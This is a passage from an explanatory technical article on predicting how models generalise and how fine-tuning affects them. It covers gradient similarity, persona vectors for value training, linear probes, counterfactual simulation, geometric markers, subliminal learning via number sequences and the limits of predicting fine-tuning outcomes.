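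A low R² didn't always make the predictions useless. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, so a chemist could still use them to rank candidates. Li and colleagues traced the bias mainly to chemistry, because the relationship between composition and energy is different for these elements. In terms of Ben-David's bound, the right answers change as well as the inputs.

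More data helped only where the training set already covered the test materials. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials raised the average error about fivefold. Nearest-neighbour distance tends to shrink as data are added, so it would have predicted an improvement.

### Differences across 109 datasets

Barbiero and colleagues found that models did modestly better inside the hull than outside it across 109 datasets, which also supports a link between coverage and accuracy. They then searched for formulas that predict the F1 scores inside and outside the hull from a dataset's characteristics, including the correlation between its features, its intrinsic dimension and, where it helped, the model's score on the training data.

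| Method | Variation in F1 explained inside the hull | Variation in F1 explained outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 67% | 45% |
| Random forest | 36% | 28% |

Scores outside the hull were therefore both lower and harder to predict. The number of features was only weakly related to test performance, although having many features makes distances uninformative in other settings. This surprised Barbiero and colleagues, but their datasets had at most 3,758 features, many of them strongly correlated. The formulas explained least about the random forest, the most accurate of the three methods.

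## Predictors that read the model's activations and gradients

Sketches of cats may have helped CLIP to recognise a sketch of a dog, but distance to the nearest training image does not measure that help. A more direct approach is to calculate how training on one example changes the network's answer on another. For a single small training step, the network's gradients give this change almost exactly.

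### The effect of one training step

Training changes a network's weights, written together as θ, to reduce a loss. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on example a, which lists how fast that loss changes with each weight. A step of gradient descent on a subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η:

θ′ = θ − η g_a.

For a small change in the weights, the loss on another example b changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient, g_b, with that change:

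L_b(θ′) − L_b(θ) ≈ g_b · (θ′ − θ) = −η (g_a · g_b).

Training on a therefore improves the model on b if the two gradients point in similar directions, makes it worse if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect if they are perpendicular. The approximation's error shrinks in proportion to η², so it matters little when η is small.

In a linear model with two weights, both still zero, and a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is the error (the output minus the right answer) times the input. Example a is the point (1, 1) with the answer 1, so its gradient is −(1, 1). Example b is the point (1, 1.2). If its answer is also 1, its gradient is −(1, 1.2), the dot product of the two gradients is 2.2, and a step on a with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on b by about 0.022. If its answer is −1, the inputs are still 0.2 apart, but the dot product is −2.2 and the same step raises the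 loss on b by about 0.022.

With the same loss, any network f that outputs a single number has

g_a · g_b = (error on a) × (error on b) × (∇f(a) · ∇f(b)),

where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the output at a with respect to the weights. In a linear model ∇f(a) is simply the input a, so similarity between inputs enters the calculation directly. In a deep network it depends on all the weights, and two similar inputs can have very different gradients.

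The formula includes the error on b, and calculating that error requires knowing the true answer for b. Without it, the last factor still shows how a step on a will move the output at b, but not whether the move is an improvement. Gradient similarity is therefore most useful when the true answers for both a and b are known, for example when grouping training examples or predicting how a planned training run will affect behaviour that existing tests cover.

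The formula also describes only one training step. The gradients change as the weights do, and behaviour can change a lot in a short stretch of training, as it did between OLMo checkpoints. Many researchers use the cosine between gradients, which can also mislead because it ignores their lengths. An example the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so training on it changes nothing.

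### Similar sentences, different gradients

Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, tested whether similar inputs have similar gradients in Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A full gradient would have 7 billion numbers per example, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

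W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and this study's rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

One study took 500 pairs of sentences from a standard test of semantic similarity. For each pair, it computed the cosine between the sentences' input embeddings and the cosine between their LoRA gradients. The embedding cosine was a poor predictor of the gradient cosine. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the study shows the result as a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient and covers only one model and short sentences that are unlike most fine-tuning data.

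A second experiment tested whether the difference matters in practice. Sridharan and colleagues divided fine-tuning data into clusters, trained a separate LoRA adapter on each, and sent each new question to one of the adapters. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on a mixture of finance, fiction, code and mathematics, and on two sets of mathematics problems.

| How they divided the data | Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
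|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everything | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Random clusters | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Clusters of similar embeddings | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
| Clusters of similar gradients | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

Gradients gave the best clusters on the mixture, GSM8K and MATH. Embeddings achieved about half of the gradients' improvement on the mixture and most of it on GSM8K, but were far behind on MATH.

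A small classifier that read only a new question's text assigned it to a cluster with 99.4% accuracy in 3.9 milliseconds. Embedding similarity was 95.1% accurate. The question's gradient gave 96.4% accuracy, but computing it took about two seconds. The text therefore contains the information needed to assign a cluster, at least for broad groups such as code and fiction. But a general-purpose similarity score weights that information wrongly, and Sridharan and colleagues needed the gradients to find out which differences mattered.

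### How training on one value affects others

A developer who trains a model to be more empathetic may want to know in advance whether it will also become less honest. Liu and colleagues tested such predictions using 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 49 of these values one at a time. One set of runs used 4,000 pairs of better and worse replies for each value, and another used example replies for the model to imitate.

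They then scored the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's score for following a value is a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect of the training is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

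To predict these effects, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector and used the cosine between two vectors as the prediction. They obtained the vectors in several ways:

- They embedded a written description of the value with a separate sentence-embedding model.
- They embedded example replies that follow the value and replies that violate it with the same sentence-embedding model, and took the difference.
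- They ran both sorts of reply through the base model and took the difference between its average activations, which is known as a persona vector.
- They computed the direction in which training on the examples would push the base model's activations, using gradients.
- They briefly fine-tuned the model towards the value and against it, and took the difference between the two sets of weights.

The figures of 0.05 for descriptions and 0.45 for the best activation-based methods are averages over all the models and both kinds of training. Embedding example replies instead of descriptions worked substantially better without any access to the model, so the descriptions failed partly because of the choice of text. The activation-based methods still did significantly better than the example replies.

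No cosine could predict the effects perfectly, because the cosine between two values is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect empathy more than training on empathy affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any symmetric measure to a correlation of about 0.89. A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so it can help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

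Persona vectors also predicted how firmly a model keeps to several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to the values it was trained on. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors held to their values better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between descriptions was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

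### Facts that support further learning

Mehri and Schütze (2026) report much stronger correlations in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They studied which of a model's existing facts help it to learn new ones. For each of 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, they gave every answer an arbitrary new label, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places with their new labels, without revealing the rule, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can get Munich right only by using what it already knows about the two cities.

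Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could read the original answer. The measurement had four steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "Paris is located in" through the original model and record the activations at the word "Paris".
2. Reduce the activations to 16 numbers by principal component analysis, and rescale each number to unit variance.
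3. Train a linear classifier to predict the continent from these numbers, and test it on places left out of its training.
4. Average the accuracy over the possible answers, and subtract the accuracy of always guessing the commonest one.

In each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this score correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the held-out subjects after fine-tuning. The model's ability to reproduce the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.74. A model may reliably reproduce the fact that a city is in Europe and still fail to use it.

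The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled simultaneously for recall of the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the subjects occur in a large pretraining corpus. Changing the random labels and the training seed made almost no difference, nor did replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories.

A high correlation is expected because the probe and the fine-tuned model learn to sort the same places into the same groups, and both must then classify places they haven't seen. Renaming Europe "crab" doesn't change which places belong together. The probe therefore approximates the fine-tuning with less compute, which makes it useful in practice, but it also makes the correlation weaker evidence that linear structure causes the generalisation.

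The correlations compare whole relations, and prediction was less exact for single subjects. When a fine-tuned model gave a wrong label, Mehri and Schütze looked up which original answer that label stood for and tested which of several explanations would have predicted it. The probe's three highest-ranked answers included that answer for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after they shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's three most probable answers included it for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe therefore helps somewhat to predict the model's errors, but most errors remain unexplained.

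### Testing how the model reached its answer

Predicting whether one particular answer is correct is closer to the original purpose of distance tests. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made such predictions in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used tasks where other researchers had already at least partly worked out how a model computes its answer.

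In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct solution compares the price with each limit, and researchers can locate the directions in the activations that hold the result of a comparison. Huang and colleagues take that part of the activations from a new prompt and transplant it into an older prompt that the model answered correctly. If Q is the matrix that picks out the relevant directions, the combined activations are

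r = (I − QᵀQ) r_old + QᵀQ r_new.

Everything except the result of the comparison comes from the old prompt. Huang and colleagues then check whether the model gives the output that the transplanted result implies, repeat this with many old prompts, and average over them. The transplanted result should work in these prompts if the model solved the new prompt in its usual way, but should often fail if the model reached its answer another way. They call the method counterfactual simulation.

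They compared it with the model's confidence and with linear probes trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The test prompts changed the wording or format without changing the task, and half the answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) of the best variant of each method in five of the ten settings.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
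|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about people and places, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten settings. The probe's result in the first row illustrates a general risk of model-dependent measures. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.96 on ordinary price prompts, but only 0.63 when the currency changed. Many features of the activations correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but only some of them help produce those answers.

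Huang and colleagues also tried a measure that resembles a distance test. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the possible values of the internal variable and treated low confidence as a sign of error. Confidence can be low if the activations are close to the boundary between two values or outside the region that the known values occupy. This measure needs less computation than transplanting, but it was usually less accurate.

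The main obstacle to using counterfactual simulation is that someone has to know roughly how the model solves the task. Exam questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format. On ordinary versions of these questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly worse than confidence at 0.81. It also requires running the model once for each old prompt and each token it generates.

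### Geometric markers of a whole model

A developer choosing between pretrained networks usually takes the one with the highest test accuracy. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for measurements that would show which network's embeddings will be more useful for new classes of image. They treat each class as a cloud of embeddings in the last hidden layer and ask how few random directions are enough to keep the clouds linearly separable at least half of the time. This number is

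N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes, R measures how far each cloud spreads relative to its centre, and D, the effective dimension, measures how many directions it spreads in. Ψ, called utility, is between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them.

They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different designs and settings, then froze each one and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100. The networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 but very different accuracy on the new classes, where those with higher D and Ψ tended to do better. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that networks whose embeddings had fewer dimensions did better. But Yu and colleagues tested classes that the networks had trained on, and separating new classes may require features that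 were useless for separating the old ones.

Chou and colleagues then applied the two markers to 20 public ImageNet designs, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. In the 126 comparisons on other datasets where the markers favoured one set, they correctly predicted which would do better 92 times (73%). The reported success rate for choosing by ImageNet accuracy is 37%.

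That contrast exaggerates what the markers add. The 37% matches 67 correct predictions out of 180, the number of comparisons for all 20 designs, while the 126 comparisons cover only 14. For 13 of those 14, the markers pointed to the older weights. According to the detailed results, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers' advantage over that rule comes entirely from one design, Wide ResNet. For the largest vision transformer, only one of their nine predictions was correct.

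The markers don't apply to every kind of change either. On corrupted images of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the strongest predictor. Each marker also has a single value per network, whatever the new dataset, so it can help to choose between networks but can't show which inputs a network will get wrong. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are therefore the better evidence, and they concern choosing a network for new classes.

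### Number sequences that pass on a preference

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes an extreme case of training data affecting answers on an apparently unrelated subject. A teacher language model that has a trait, such as a preference for cats, writes sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. They did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

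No distance between texts could predict this effect, because number sequences from a teacher without the trait would be just as far from a question about animals. The distance would also be the same for every student, even though the effect varies between students.

Gradients help to explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input x, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces half the squared difference between the outputs moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

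η Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever x is. If Δ was a gradient step towards some objective, then to first order the student's step improves that objective or leaves it the same. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind. If the two models start from different weights, JΔ no longer describes the difference between their outputs, so the argument fails.

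This doesn't guarantee that the student moves closer to the teacher on every question. Suppose both models compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the same w₂, but the teacher's w₁ is 0.1 higher. One training step on the teacher's output at (1, 5), with η = 0.01, raises the student's weights by 0.001 and 0.005. At (1, −1), the teacher's output is 0.1 above the student's original output, but the step lowers the student's output by 0.004.

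The effect proved fragile in later experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B generate 10,000 number sequences under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, to love a particular animal. They then fine-tuned the same model on these sequences, using an ordinary system prompt that called it either Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of its answers that mentioned wolves after fine-tuning, compared with 8.9% before.

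| Name in fine-tuning | Name in the test | LoRA rank 4 | LoRA rank 32 | LoRA rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 9.1% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 17.6% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

At rank 32, wolves appeared in 96% of one fine-tuned model's answers or in fewer than 1%, depending on a name in the system prompt. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They also found it in Gemma 3, as Schrodi and colleagues had, but not in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, they transmitted preferences for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, though not for dolphins.

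A shared starting model is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The teachers in these experiments had a special prompt rather than changed weights, so the argument about Δ applies to them only loosely. The claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA is well supported for the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. It is less certain for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

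These results also make prediction harder for measures that use the model. Most of the effect remained when Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it largely vanished when they switched the adapter on everywhere except that word. Someone who measured the model's activations with a different system prompt could easily miss the change.

### Can one model's embeddings serve for another?

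If different models arranged inputs the same way, a developer could measure distances in an open model and apply them to a closed one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as models get larger, they become more similar in which inputs they place close together.

The value study offers some support. Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the persona vectors of every pair of values, separately for each of their four models and both kinds of training. The resulting tables were much alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 and none below 0.75. The models don't need to share coordinates for this comparison, because rotating all of a model's vectors together changes their individual numbers but not the cosines between them.

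Even so, a correlation of 0.84 between two models' similarities doesn't guarantee that one set can replace the other. Suppose model B's similarities have a correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training B, and model A's similarities have a correlation of 0.84 with B's. If A's similarities contain no other information about those effects, their correlation with the effects would be 0.84 × 0.45 = 0.38, which is nearly as good. But the two correlations alone allow any value from −0.11 to 0.86, because the part of B's similarities that predicts the effects might be missing from A's.

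Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They used the persona vectors of one OLMo model to sort values into four groups, then checked whether training other models on values in the same group had similar effects. They scored the grouping by how much better it did than random groups of the same sizes. For the smaller Qwen model with preference training, it scored 3.02, compared with 1.94 and 0.99 for two existing classifications based on descriptions or theories of values. It also did clearly better than both in the other three Qwen runs. One model's representation can therefore give a useful coarse picture of another's behaviour. However, the evidence comes from only two families of models, and models trained on similar web text may agree more than models in general.

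Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a separate CLIP model to measure how similar test images were to the training images, and this similarity still tracked how often the CLIP model under study classified sketches correctly. The two models had the same kind of training, which probably helped. Yauney and colleagues used an unrelated sentence-embedding model to compare questions with the training text, and found no reliable relationship between similarity and accuracy.

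An embedding taken from another model can capture only what the two models have in common. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed only in their random seeds, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied widely, so the shared part of their representations can't have fully determined that accuracy. Subliminal learning also depends on details that similar models may not share. Distance in another model's embedding is therefore more promising for broad questions, such as which kinds of value or image belong together, than for predicting where two similar models will differ.

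### What these predictors require

Measures that use activations or gradients need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. Outsiders can instead use output probabilities, if the developer provides them, or test the model's behaviour directly.

Most of the measures also need examples with known answers. Mehri and Schütze required at least 25 training subjects for each relation, and Huang and colleagues needed prompts that the model had already answered correctly. Liu and colleagues had the base model write the examples for each value, and better examples did not improve the predictions much. But they had to train hundreds of models to test whether the predictions were accurate.

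A relationship fitted in one setting may also fail in another, as the probe for correct answers did when the currency changed. Anyone relying on such a measure should test it on the kinds of changes the model will encounter, but this requires more labelled data from the settings where labels are scarce.

Finally, there is a limit to how well the result of fine-tuning can be predicted in advance. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the best possible predictor's expected squared error into two parts. No amount of trial training can remove the first part. The second comes from randomness during training, such as the order of the examples, and a short trial run can reduce it. Suppose the same settings lead to 60% accuracy in half of all runs and 80% in the other half. The best prediction from the original model and the data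 alone is 70%, which is always wrong by 10 points, but the first part of a run may show which accuracy it will reach.

Under assumptions about the later, stable phase of training, Luo and colleagues show that the reducible part can't shrink faster than K/c^α, where c is the amount of trial training and K and α depend on the task. With α = 1, halving it takes twice as much trial training, and with α = ½ it takes four times as much. If each unit of trial training costs λ, and γ converts that cost into an equivalent amount of squared error, the best length for the trial is

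c* = (αK / (γλ))^(1/(α + 1)).

With α = 1, a trial that uses four times as much compute per step should be half as long. For some tasks, measurements of the original model will be accurate enough without any trial, but for others, any reliable prediction may require much of the training it was meant to save.
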